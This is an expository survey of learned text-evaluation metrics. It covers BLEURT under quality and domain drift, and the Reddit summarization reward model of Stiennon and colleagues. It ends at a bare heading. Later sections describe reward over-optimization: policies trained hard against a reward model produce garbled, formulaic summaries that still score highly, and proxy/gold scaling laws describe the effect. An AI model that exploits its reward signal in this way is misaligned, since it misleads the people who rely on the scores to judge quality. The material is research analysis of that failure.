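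The developers also tested which of the nine tasks were useful. On the 2017 data, training on BERTScore, entailment or back-translation likelihood alone improved BLEURT, and removing any of these from the full set made it worse. Training on BLEU or ROUGE alone made BLEURT worse, and removing either from the full set improved it. This fits the bridge example, where word overlap rewards the sentence with the wrong meaning. The developers kept both because they might help on other tasks where word overlap agrees better with raters. The altered sentences provide unlimited training data, but their labels contain the errors of the programs that produced them.

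Murugesan, Swaminathan and colleagues later avoided this problem in *MISMATCH* (2023) by using rules to insert 13 kinds of error, such as a wrong number or an added negation, into about 160,000 training examples. They knew which error they had put in each sentence, so they did not need another metric to label it.

### Training on poor translations and testing on good ones

To test resistance to quality drift directly, Sellam and colleagues created artificial versions of it from the 2017 data. They chose that year because about 15 people had rated each translation, which made the average ratings very reliable. They sorted the translations by rating into ten bins of equal size, with the worst in bin 1 and the best in bin 10. They then kept each training example from bin B with probability

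1 / B^α

and each test example with probability

1 / (11 − B)^α

The skew factor α sets the strength of the drift. When α is 0, no translations are removed. When α is 1, the training data includes every translation from the worst bin but only one in ten from the best bin, and the proportions are reversed for the test data. When α is 3, the training data includes only one in a thousand translations from the best bin.

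The training set therefore also shrinks as α rises. It keeps 50.7% of its 5,344 examples at α = 0.5, 30.3% at 1.0, 20.4% at 1.5 and 11.9%, or about 640 examples, at 3.0. According to the sampling formula, about 84% of those 640 come from the worst bin, and only about six come from the better half of the data.

The developers varied the skew of the training and test data separately. As the test data became more skewed, all the metrics, including BLEU and BERTScore, agreed less with the raters, because the remaining translations were closer in quality, which made the task harder.

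Skewed training data affected only BLEURT, and the effect depended on whether it had also trained on the altered sentences. Without them, BLEURT fell below BERTScore at a skew of 1.0 and below sentence BLEU from 1.5 onward. With them, it stayed ahead of both until the skew reached 3.0.

The altered sentences probably helped because they included many good paraphrases, such as the back-translated sentence about the bridge. A model trained only on ratings of poor translations has little chance to learn what separates a good translation from an excellent one. Before BLEURT was trained on any ratings, it had learned to distinguish close paraphrases from sentences with small changes in meaning.

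The experiment is good evidence that the extra training helps, but it has limits as a test of quality drift. Part of the drop without the altered sentences may have come from having fewer training examples, not from the low quality of the translations in them. The good translations were also the best ones from 2017, and better systems may make new kinds of mistakes that don't appear in those. The test covered only single sentences in English, and no one had yet trained a translation system to raise its BLEURT score.

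### Real improvements in translation

Later WMT data show how a version of BLEURT performed on much better translations. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) tested BLEURT-20, a multilingual successor trained on ratings from 2015 to 2019, on English–German translations from 2023. They calculated the Spearman correlation between its scores and expert ratings, both for all translations and for only those without major errors.

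| Metric | All translations | Without major errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.193 | 0.094 |
| BERTScore | 0.355 | 0.190 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.618 | 0.357 |

BLEURT-20 lost about 42% of its correlation on the better translations, but BERTScore lost 46% and BLEU 51%, so the drop does not show that BLEURT's training had become outdated. BLEURT-20 remained well ahead of both, four years after the last of its training ratings. This is stronger evidence than the simulation because the translations came from new systems, but it does not settle the question of quality drift, since trained metrics did worse than some older ones in the 2025 contest.

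The results were weaker for choosing among several translations of the same source, as best-of-N selection requires. When Agrawal and colleagues compared only such translations, BLEURT-20's average correlation was 0.449, and it fell to 0.220 for sources where every translation was free of major errors. BLEURT-20 is therefore a weak guide for a developer picking the best output of a strong system. The researchers suggest that raters considered many of these translations equally good, and most metrics are poor at recognizing ties.

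### Other kinds of text

Sellam and colleagues tested BLEURT under domain drift using data from WebNLG, a 2017 contest in which systems turned facts from a database into English. Each input contained one to five facts, and each fact had a subject, a property and a value, such as a bridge, its opening year and 1932. Raters had scored 4,677 pairs of outputs and references for meaning, grammar and fluency. The researchers trained BLEURT on different shares of these ratings, from none to about half, and tested it both on systems and on inputs missing from its training data.

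BERT with no earlier training as a metric needed about a third of the WebNLG ratings to beat the older metrics on most tests, and it still lagged when judging meaning for new systems. A version trained first on the altered Wikipedia sentences needed only 836 rated examples to be competitive. Without any WebNLG ratings, the full version, which was also trained on WMT ratings, performed about as well as BERTScore.

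These results are useful to a developer who can collect a few hundred ratings. Without those ratings, BLEURT only matched a metric that needs none. WebNLG is also a fairly easy case of domain drift, because its texts are short factual statements, similar to many Wikipedia sentences.

Medical translation was much harder. For *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024), Zouhar, Ding and colleagues had linguists with medical experience mark errors in about 25,000 translated segments from biomedical abstracts, in 11 language pairs. They compared each metric's tau on these texts with its tau on WMT data from 2022.

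| Metric | WMT | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 |
| COMET (2022, direct assessment) | 0.304 | 0.269 |

BLEURT's agreement fell by more than half, while BLEU's and BERTScore's rose. BLEU's rise suggests that the biomedical translations were not harder to rank, so the problem probably lay in BLEURT's training. COMET also lost much of its lead but still did better than BLEU and BERTScore, so BLEURT's result is an extreme case and does not show that older metrics are generally better outside the news.

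A few new ratings helped here as well. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to COMET's training raised its tau on these texts from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. Training COMET's underlying language model on medical text without ratings did not help, though the same step improved BERTScore. COMET's weakness thus seemed to come from its training on ratings, not from a language model trained on too little medical text.

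*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a smaller study, found similar results when comparing metrics on English translations of Galen, an ancient Greek physician and philosopher. BERTScore had a correlation of 0.75 with human quality scores, while BLEURT had only 0.32. The sample was small, and COMET, which is also trained on ratings, did relatively well, so the study is only weak evidence against trained metrics as a group.

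### BLEURT-20 and the move to other languages

The developers' first multilingual version skipped the extra training stage on altered sentences, which had given inconclusive results in early tests. For the 2020 contest, Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT models on ratings in many languages at once, and ratings in one language often improved the metric in others. Their larger model agreed with raters on 2019 translations into Gujarati, Kazakh and Lithuanian better than the other metrics they compared, although the training data contained no ratings for those languages. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022) returned to the original method in *RoBLEURT Submission for the WMT2021 Metrics Task*. They trained on a very large number of synthetic pairs and reported the best agreement on eight of ten language pairs into English from the 2020 contest.

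BLEURT-20, the version Google Research has recommended since October 2021, builds on RemBERT, a larger language model trained on text in more than 100 languages. Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, tested nearly the same model on 2020 translations out of English. Its average agreement with raters, measured by a version of tau, was 0.523, compared with 0.498 for the earlier multilingual BLEURT and 0.524 for COMET. According to *BLEURT Checkpoints*, the final training data combined about 430,000 rated translations with 160,000 artificial pairs. These pairs were much simpler than the altered Wikipedia sentences. In some, the output was an exact copy of the reference, and in others a string of random tokens, to give the model clear examples of perfect and worthless translations. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) says random pairs were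 added to a closely related version's training data because very bad translations often appear among the many candidates from which a system selects its output. BLEURT-20's scores run from roughly 0 for a random output to 1 for a perfect one. Google Research has tested it on 13 languages and expects it to work in principle for the others that RemBERT covers.

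## The summary reward model of Stiennon et al. as a metric

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe a learned metric that reads a Reddit post and its summary and scores the summary. Unlike BLEURT, it needs no reference. The OpenAI team, which included Ryan Lowe of the ADEM project, built it as a reward model for training a summarizer. Training against it improved the summaries at first, but too much training made them worse. The team also tested the reward model in detail as a metric.

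A year earlier, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, trained a similar model on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used about 60,000 human judgments, but their raters favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, which was not what the researchers wanted the model to learn.

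### Reddit posts and trained raters

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million such posts and kept 123,169, about two thirds of which concern relationships. They required each summary to be 24 to 48 tokens long, because longer summaries can cover more and length might otherwise dominate the comparisons. They avoided the usual news dataset because copying an article's first three sentences already gives a strong summary. Their raters preferred those three sentences to the human-written references.

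Raters then compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, each pair covering a single post. The summaries came from the original posters and from many versions of the team's own systems. According to the paper's appendix, about 28,000 pairs included a human-written reference, and about 14,700 included output from a system trained against an earlier version of the reward model. The final reward model's training data therefore included some text produced by training against a reward model, while the training data for ADEM and BLEURT had no comparable examples.

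To avoid the mismatch that Ziegler and colleagues had found, the researchers supervised the raters closely. They compared many summaries themselves and wrote instructions based on their disagreements. They hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, paid them by the hour, and kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers during training. The instructions put the most weight on whether a summary captured the essence of the post, followed by clarity and accuracy. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. They then marked on a 9-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could monitor agreement. The researchers also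 discussed difficult cases with raters in a chat room and on video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

On summaries from one of the team's smaller systems, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference may be due to chance. In the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, raters and researchers chose the same summary out of four 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% for guessing. These figures come from an appendix table; the main text gives 46% for raters and researchers. The two projects used different tasks, but the gap between raters and researchers had clearly narrowed.

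Even so, individual judgments remained noisy. Across the training data, two raters agreed on 72% of pairs. Taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. However, the team usually collected only one judgment per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Dropping judgments from less reliable raters did not make the reward model more accurate, and dropping judgments that raters were unsure about made it slightly less accurate.

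### Learning from pairs instead of scores

The researchers built the reward model from a language model similar to GPT-3 that they had already trained to summarize Reddit posts. They added a linear layer that outputs a single number, r, for each post and summary. They made two main versions, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

No rater ever gave a value for r. The training assumes instead that the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one summary:

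P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

| Score of preferred summary minus score of the other | Probability given to the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
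| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A model that scores the preferred summary 1 point higher gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73 and has a loss of 0.31. Widening the gap to 3 points lowers the loss by only 0.26. If the model scores the preferred summary 3 points lower, the loss is 3.05. Training therefore changes the model most on pairs that it ranks wrongly by a wide margin.

When raters disagree, the loss also discourages overconfidence. Suppose 73 out of 100 raters prefer summary A. A gap of 1 gives an average loss of 0.58, while a gap of 3 gives 0.86 because the 27 dissenting raters add much more to the loss. The loss is lowest when the probability implied by the gap matches the share of raters who prefer A. The gap reflects how consistently raters would choose A, not how much better A is. A small flaw that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious error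 that many readers miss.

BLEURT instead learns to predict each rating. Suppose raters give two texts 80 and 70 out of 100, and a metric predicts 60 and 50. The order and the 10-point gap are right, but the squared error is 400 for each text. A pairwise loss doesn't change under such a shift because it depends only on the difference between the two predicted scores.

The disadvantage is that the loss does not fix the level of the scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every summary of one post would leave the loss unchanged. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written references averaged zero, but this sets only the overall level. A summary of one post that scores 2 is not necessarily better than a summary of another post that scores 1. Two systems that summarize the same posts can still be compared, because any shift for a post affects both equally.

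Böhm and colleagues tried both kinds of loss on the same ratings, which they converted into pairs for the pairwise loss. Their best model had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.487 with squared error and 0.505 with the pairwise loss. ROUGE on single words reached only 0.290, so training on human judgments mattered much more than the choice of loss.

The stronger argument for comparing pairs of summaries is that it avoids two problems with numerical ratings. Ziegler and colleagues had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but two good raters often used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the summaries changed during the project. Comparisons also discard information, however, because the loss depends only on which summary the rater chose and not on how sure the rater was.

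### Agreement with raters

Böhm and colleagues pointed out that a good reward is not necessarily a good metric. A reward mainly has to separate the best summaries from the rest on one task, while a metric should rank summaries of every quality and type. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on four sets of summaries. The first two came from systems trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The third came from the policy, the 6.7B summarizer they had trained against the reward model. The fourth contained summaries of news articles, which were not in the reward model's training data. The table shows how often each method agreed with a single rater's choice.

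| Method | 1.3B imitation model | 6.7B imitation model | Trained policy | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| Another rater | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |

In every comparison, both summaries came from the same system. This makes the test much stricter than ADEM's, where a metric could do well by detecting which system wrote a reply. On the first set, the 6.7B reward model agreed with a rater slightly more often than a second rater did. Its 70.8% agreement corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.42 if ties are ignored, compared with 0.15 for ROUGE.

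Agreement was about 8 points lower on the policy's summaries, both for the 6.7B reward model and between raters. ROUGE did no better than guessing. As with BLEURT on better translations, the similar drops for the model and the raters suggest that the summaries had become harder to rank, not that the reward model had suddenly stopped working. But the figure for raters has a standard error of 5.9 points, so these results cannot show whether the reward model was slightly better or worse than a second rater.

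The reward model trained only on Reddit posts, so its agreement with raters on news summaries may be evidence that it learned something general about summaries, but a metric that mostly rewarded length could have produced much of that agreement. Choosing the longer news summary agreed with raters 62.4% of the time, only about 4 points less than the reward model. On Reddit summaries from the 1.3B imitation model, the reward model's lead over this rule was 16 points. Longer news summaries often do cover more, so preferring them is not always a mistake.

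An independent replication found similar agreement. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained reward models on the 92,858 comparisons in the training part of OpenAI's public data. They used openly available language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. On Reddit comparisons held back for testing, the three reward models agreed with raters 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of the time. On news, they agreed 62.7%, 66.5% and 68.6% of the time.

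The averages hide large differences between batches of comparisons. The smallest model's agreement ranged from 51% to 77%, and the largest model's from 63% to 77%. Some batches contained summaries from combinations of systems that were missing from the training data, so a developer who tests a metric on only one batch could get a misleading result.

Huang and colleagues also sorted the comparisons by the raters' marks on the 9-point scale. Their largest model was right on 77% of pairs marked 9 and 80% of those marked 1, but only about 59% of those marked 4 and 58% of those marked 6. They took 1 to mean very low confidence, so the high accuracy there puzzled them. Stiennon and colleagues' description of the scale suggests that 1 and 9 probably both mean the rater was sure, but about opposite summaries. If so, the reward model did best where raters were confident and worst where they found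 the choice close.

### More data and larger models

To find out how agreement with raters depends on scale, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised agreement by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

These gains are small given how much work human judgments take. If the trend continued, gaining 5 points from data alone would require about 23 times as many comparisons, or roughly 1.5 million. The original data took thousands of hours of raters' work. A developer could expect the same gain from a model about seven times as large, without collecting any new judgments.

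A larger model can reach higher agreement by improving on typical summaries while getting worse on unusual ones. The researchers therefore also tested both reward models on pairs in which they knew one summary was better, or had at least intended it to be.

### Reversed roles, repeated titles and length

The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model preferred the summary that the researchers considered better. Guessing would give 50%. The figures come from the appendix. The main text gives 92.9% and 97.2% for reversed roles, but the difference has no practical importance.

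| Intended to be better | Intended to be worse | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Title of the post | Title of a random other post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences in shuffled order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Human-written reference | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |
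| Title of the post | Same title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference for an embarrassing story | Same reference with "What should I do?" added | 34.3% | 74.5% |

A summary with reversed roles has nearly the same words as the original, but the 6.7B reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. ADEM, by comparison, gave replies the same average score when their words were in reverse order.

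The larger, 6.7B model did much worse than the smaller one on repeated titles. It scored a title printed twice above the single title in about 42% of cases, even though the repetition adds no information and looks strange. Raters had probably seen few summaries of this kind, so their comparisons would have done little to train the model to penalize them. Its tendency to give longer text higher scores may also have contributed.

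The 1.3B model had a different weakness, in that it usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" at the end, even for posts from a part of Reddit where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. Most of the training posts came from places where people do ask for advice, and good summaries of those posts often end with the question. The model seems to have learned to reward the question whether or not it fits the post.

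Another test measured sensitivity to small improvements. The researchers asked raters to improve summaries with as few changes as possible. Other raters, who did not know which version was edited, preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time, and the 6.7B reward model preferred it 82.8% of the time. In one example, an editor changed "pining after a guy" to "pining after my ex", and the score rose by 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% chance that a rater would prefer the new version. But in a summary about a smashed phone, the score fell by 0.64 when an editor corrected "I lost a good friend" to "I lost a good phone".

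The overall result hides the 6.7B reward model's bias toward longer summaries. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for raters. The appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2% instead, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When an improvement made the summary longer, the model preferred it about as often as raters did (89.2% and 88.6%, reported only in the appendix). The appendix figures imply that only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, which explains why the average looks so good.

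Increasing the model's size did little to correct this. According to the appendix, the 1.3B model preferred shortening edits 63.6% of the time, 2.4 points below the 6.7B model's rate.

The reward model's bias towards longer summaries may have influenced one of the team's own checks. They used the model to score summaries they had filtered out of the dataset. These scored more than 0.5 points lower on average, which the team took as confirmation that they were worse. But the filter had removed summaries shorter than 24 tokens, and the model would tend to score those lower whatever their quality.

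Part of the bias probably comes from the raters' choices. In the public training data, Huang and colleagues found that the median preferred summary had 32 tokens and the median rejected one had 30. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that preferred answers also tend to be longer in other datasets. Raters may choose longer texts for good reasons, such as better coverage. But the loss rewards anything that predicts the choice, so a model can learn to score summaries higher just for being longer.

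Later work shows that reward models can favor some features more than their raters do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote chatbot answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and had three people judge each pair. Reward models and LLM judges disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12) but a positive one with a reward model's preferences (0.36), so the raters' taste cannot fully explain the reward model's preferences.

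Developers have since tried to remove length bias, and have sometimes created the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with short and long versions of correct answers. All five showed a length bias. An older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalized them, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two length-correction methods made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their errors on questions where raters preferred the longer answer.

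### Why matching a single rater is not enough

The 6.7B reward model agreed with raters about as often as they agreed with each other. Two raters disagree partly because both make mistakes, so this level of agreement doesn't show that the model had reached a human ceiling or could replace a careful reader.

Suppose that every rater picks the better summary 80% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

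0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

This is close to the 68.6% that Stiennon and colleagues measured on summaries from the 1.3B imitation model. A perfect metric would agree with a single rater 80% of the time, so the real ceiling would be well above 68%. On the same assumptions, the reward model's 70.8% agreement means it picks the better summary about 85% of the time, slightly more often than a single rater does.

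Real raters find some pairs harder than others, so these numbers are only a rough guide. The team's data still show that people can do better than a single rater. On the same summaries, the majority choice of at least three raters agreed with researchers 84.4% of the time, compared with 77.7% for single raters and 78.0% for the 6.7B reward model. With standard errors of 3 to 4 points, the difference between the group and the reward model could be due to chance. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but discussion can persuade people to accept a colleague's mistake.

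A similar effect appears when language models label texts for social research. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared such labels with those of three human coders and found that the models generally agreed more with the coders' majority vote than with individual coders. Using the majority vote raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, by 0.08 on average. An automatic method can therefore look worse than it is when it agrees poorly with one person, and closer to perfect than it is when people agree poorly with each other.

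The more important difference is in the kind of errors that raters and the reward model make. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Running the reward model three times doesn't improve accuracy, because it gives the same answer each time. Training a second reward model on the same comparisons may not help much either. The 1.3B and 6.7B models chose the same summary in 78.8% of pairs from the 1.3B imitation model, compared with 68.6% for two raters. Some of this extra agreement is good, because the models don't have random lapses of attention, but some of it may come from shared mistakes.

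For example, if every rater had a 76.4% chance of preferring an edit that shortened a summary, the majority of three raters would prefer it about 86% of the time. The reward model would still prefer 62.6% of these edits, however often a developer repeated the test.

Such errors do not average out over a larger test set, and they can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose raters prefer a concise system's summaries to a wordy system's on 60% of posts, but the reward model, because of its bias toward length, scores the concise summaries higher on only 48%. A test on 10,000 posts would then look like clear evidence for the wordy system.

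Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured how much of several metrics' error is of this kind. They looked at how often a metric picks the wrong system out of two, and separated errors that would remain with unlimited test data from those due to chance. On translation data, BLEURT disagreed with the raters in 12.8% of cases, and 10.8 percentage points of this would have remained with unlimited data. On news summaries, ROUGE disagreed with them in 29.6% of cases, and 29.4 points would have remained. Wei and Jia did not test the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues. They also defined the better system as the one that an unlimited number of raters would score higher, so their method cannot detect mistakes that most raters share.

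Their results also support using metrics. Human judgments vary so much that a small sample can easily favor the wrong system, especially when two systems are close in quality. In those cases, some translation metrics were more reliable than the human evaluation because their scores varied less. A reward model could have the same advantage over a handful of raters when two summarizers produce summaries of similar style and length. If one produces shorter summaries, the known length bias could easily outweigh this advantage.

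## Training a summarizer against the reward model

When Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarizer against their reward model, raters preferred its output to human-written summaries. But when they trained other versions much harder against an earlier reward model, the summaries became misspelled and formulaic, even though the reward model still scored them highly. Later researchers measured this effect and tested ways to prevent it.

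### A reward with a penalty

The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model, which was trained to imitate human-written summaries. It writes a summary of a Reddit post, and the reward model scores the finished text. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make summaries with higher rewards than expected more likely. Training ran for a million summaries and took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7B policy.

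The reward is the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π_RL(y|x) and π_SFT(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the supervised model write that summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. If training has made a summary 1,000 times as likely, the logarithm is 6.9, and the summary loses 0.35 points with β at 0.05, the value used for the final policies.

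The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the supervised model's. It was 14 for the final 6.7B policy, so a typical summary was about e¹⁴, or 1.2 million, times as likely as before training. For a 40-token summary, this is a factor of only about 1.4 per token.

The penalty keeps the policy from writing nearly the same thing every time. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are most reliable. But it is a soft limit, and its strength depends on β. In theory, the ideal policy multiplies each summary's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. If one summary scores a point higher than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of 17 when β is 0.35 and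 about 485 million when β is 0.05. Real training may not reach this ideal, but in runs against an earlier reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 still raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19.

### Better summaries, partly because they were longer

Raters preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7B policy did even better. Raters gave its summaries 7 out of 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references. The summaries improved most in how much of the post's important information they covered.

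The policies had also learned to write longer summaries, near the upper end of the allowed length. To estimate how much this helped, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. It predicts each choice from the two systems being compared and the ratio of the summaries' lengths:

log odds(A preferred to B) = a_A − a_B + b log(length of A / length of B)

The constants a_A and a_B measure the quality of the two systems, and b measures the effect of length. Setting the length term to zero gives the expected preference between summaries of equal length. Suppose a policy's summaries are 25% longer than the references and win 70% of comparisons, which is a log odds of 0.85. If b is 1, length contributes log 1.25, or 0.22. The remaining 0.62 corresponds to a win rate of 65% at equal length.

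In the real data, controlling for length lowered the preference for the policies' summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7B policy still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

The regression treats length as if it had nothing to do with quality. If a longer summary wins because it includes an important fact, the correction removes a real improvement. It also doesn't correct for any other feature that the policy might have learned to exaggerate. The 65% is still good evidence that the policy learned more than to write longer summaries.

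### Training too hard

To find out how far they could optimize against the reward model, the team trained a series of policies with different values of β against an earlier 1.3B version, trained on about 47,000 of the eventual 64,832 comparisons. Only about 2,600 of those included a summary from a policy trained with PPO, and that policy had a KL divergence of just 1.8. Raters compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, and the team compared the results with the reward model's predictions.

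With light training, the preference predicted by the reward model and the raters' actual preference both rose. With more training, the predicted preference kept rising while the actual preference levelled off and then fell. Eventually the two were anti-correlated, so the reward model favoured the summaries that raters liked less. Pushing outputs toward a metric past the point where human-judged quality stops rising is called over-optimization.

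The researchers printed samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. One post was by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a plea for help. In a summary about a broken fridge, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" the repair. Most of the samples share three question marks in the middle, something "negatively effecting" something else, the invented word "thoghtwise" and a final "pls" or "pls halp".

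The researchers noted that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. The summaries also pack in many details, and their closing pleas may be an exaggerated form of "What should I do?", an ending that the final 1.3B reward model scored higher. Raters had probably never seen text like this when they compared summaries for the training data.

The final reward model was trained on many more outputs from trained policies than the earlier version, and it may withstand more optimization. The published curve covers only the earlier version, so it does not show where the final model would fail.

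### Choosing the best of N summaries

Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to optimize against a metric because it requires no training. The researchers drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3B supervised model and kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models. Raters then judged the selected summaries. Quality stopped improving sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and ROUGE's best result was well below that of every reward model. Over-optimization therefore also affects metrics that are not learned.

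For best-of-N, the KL divergence from the original model depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive this, label each summary with u, the share of the model's summaries that score lower. For a random summary, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, it has the density N u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected summaries, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, which gives the formula. It assumes that no two summaries tie. A language model can write the same text twice, so the formula is strictly an upper bound, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*

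Best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence from the supervised model of 1.2 for N = 8 and 6.6 for N = 2,048. Reaching the final 6.7B policy's value of 14 would take more than 3 million samples per post. However, two policies with the same KL divergence can differ in how strongly they are optimized against the reward model. When best-of-N and PPO reached the same average reward, raters found their summaries about equally good, although the PPO policy had moved farther from the supervised model. Some of the changes PPO makes increase the KL divergence without affecting the score.

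### The experiment with a model as the judge

Measuring these curves precisely would take a very large number of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimize a policy against a proxy and check every output with the gold model, without collecting more human comparisons.

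They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The original policy scores zero. The constants α and β are fitted to each experiment, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight in the reward. α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly over-optimization reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000. The PPO formula cannot be exact for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

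To find the best-of-N peak, set the slope of the curve to zero:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β)

The gold score reaches its maximum of α²/(4β) at distance d = α/(2β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives this distance as the maximum score.) If the gains had continued at their initial rate, the score at that distance would have been αd, which is twice as high. The table shows an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2.

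| N | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak comes at about 1,400 samples, but a developer who stops at 64 still gets 92% of the possible gain. If β were 0.1, the peak would move to d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples, so nobody would over-optimize a reward model that good by best-of-N selection.

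For PPO, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. The peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.40 to 0.35 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 20 to 41 and the gold score from 1.8 to 2.2.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues showed that the expected gain in true quality is then a fixed share of the gain in the proxy's score:

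share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, three quarters of every gain in score is a real gain in quality. Further optimization then improves the text by less than the score rises, but never makes it worse. Quality falls only if the errors grow or change direction as the outputs become less like the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model scores them higher, but the policy can then produce answers so long that extra length makes them worse. The researchers attributed most of the decline to errors of this kind.

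In one example, selecting answers by proxy score goes wrong on the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34.

### The effects of model size and data

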